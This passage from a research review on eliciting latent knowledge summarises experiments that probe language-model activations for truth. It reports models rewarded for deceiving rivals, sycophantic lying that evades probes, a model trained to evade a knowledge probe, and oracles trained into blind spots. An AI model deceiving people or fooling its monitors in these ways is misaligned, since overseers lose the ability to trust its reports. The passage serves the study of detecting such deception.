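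After a procedure meant to erase dangerous knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never known. This drop is a useful check on the method, because a method that produced correct answers whether or not the model knew them would not be measuring what the model knows.

Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the direction. Adding it to the activations for a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This is better evidence of knowledge than an accurate probe alone, since ARC's informal test requires the model to use the feature.

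However, the direction might represent "the answer that an examiner would mark as correct." Both interpretations give the same answer to every question Dingeto used, so the experiment does not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. The method also requires the true answer to be among the options, and it failed on a model that Dingeto trained to evade it.

An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations, is closer to the reporter that ARC imagined. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested such oracles on Taboo models, which keep a word secret. Further training on a Taboo model's activations could give the oracle a blind spot for the concept it was supposed to reveal. Training a reporter on the model it has to read can thus make it worse, even when the secret is an ordinary word.

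### When the truth and another label agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) contains the closest experimental match to ARC's two reporters. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value to an ally and its opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the task calls for give the same label, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either.

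With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. The table shows each probe's AUROC for the truth at the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
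| Qwen 2.5 14B, told to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gives rivals a constant answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, gives rivals a constant answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first three rows, the probe trained on allies ranks nearly everything backward. The last column shows that the model still represented the truth and that a linear probe could find it. Someone who saw only the score of the probe trained on allies might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

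In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B several versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and compared two probes on the same activations. On one version, both probes scored perfectly with allies, but with rivals one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. No test on the trusted cases, those with allies, would have shown which probe to rely on with rivals.

This confirms ARC's claim that correct labels on trusted cases may not determine what a reporter learns. The remedy in the table is to add cases where the two labels differ, with correct answers, but developers have no such cases for undetectable tampering. Jayabahu also used about twice as many examples for the second probe, which may explain some of the improvement.

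As in Mallen's experiments, the order of the computation helped identify the truth. In four of the deceptive models, the probe trained only on allies was perfectly accurate at earlier layers and gave reversed answers at later ones, so a rule that preferred early layers would have selected an accurate probe. ARC's counterexample to such rules requires a model that computes what people will believe before it computes the truth, and neither experiment included such a model.

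A probe can also fail because it reads a layer that is too early. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements, but those in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated versions. They may have learned to detect whether two things belong together, such as "Paris" and "France," which gives the wrong answer for "Paris is not in France." Probes on the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

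How well a probe detects falsehoods also depends on the type of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and many worked on other kinds. They failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. This is especially relevant to ELK because a human simulator also gives people the answer they already believe. Probes trained on every kind of data did well on all of them, so the model did have a general direction for truth, but probes trained on narrower data did not find it.

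### How simple the truth was to read

Linear probes trained on suitable labels usually found the truth. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels in Bob's contexts, it closed 98% of the gap between his answers and the truth. Dingeto's method reached 82% accuracy with Gemma 2 9B using only 10 questions that the model could answer. A version that found the direction without labels did almost as well. These results are evidence against ARC's pessimistic assumption for the models and facts tested.

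A preference for simple reporters may still fail to select the truth. In Jayabahu's experiment, the true value and the answer the task called for were both linear functions of the activations, so a penalty on the number of weights would favor neither. In ARC's counterexample, translation is far more complex than simulation, but a complexity penalty can fail even when the two are equally simple.

Probes did worse in some cases. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the questions for Mistral 7B, the average probe closed 41% of the gap instead of 63%. In a version of Jayabahu's game where the model had to infer the secret value, probes did no better than chance through layer 16, and two of the later scores for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.87 and 0.96 instead of 1. On Roger and colleagues' dataset of programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, even a probe trained on the true labels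 did poorly. The model was also poor at predicting the tests, so it may not have represented the answers internally.

The facts in these experiments were mostly sums, cities, exam answers and values stated in the prompt, all of which people already have concepts for. None of the studies tested a predictor trained on sensor readings, where a severe ontology mismatch would be more likely.
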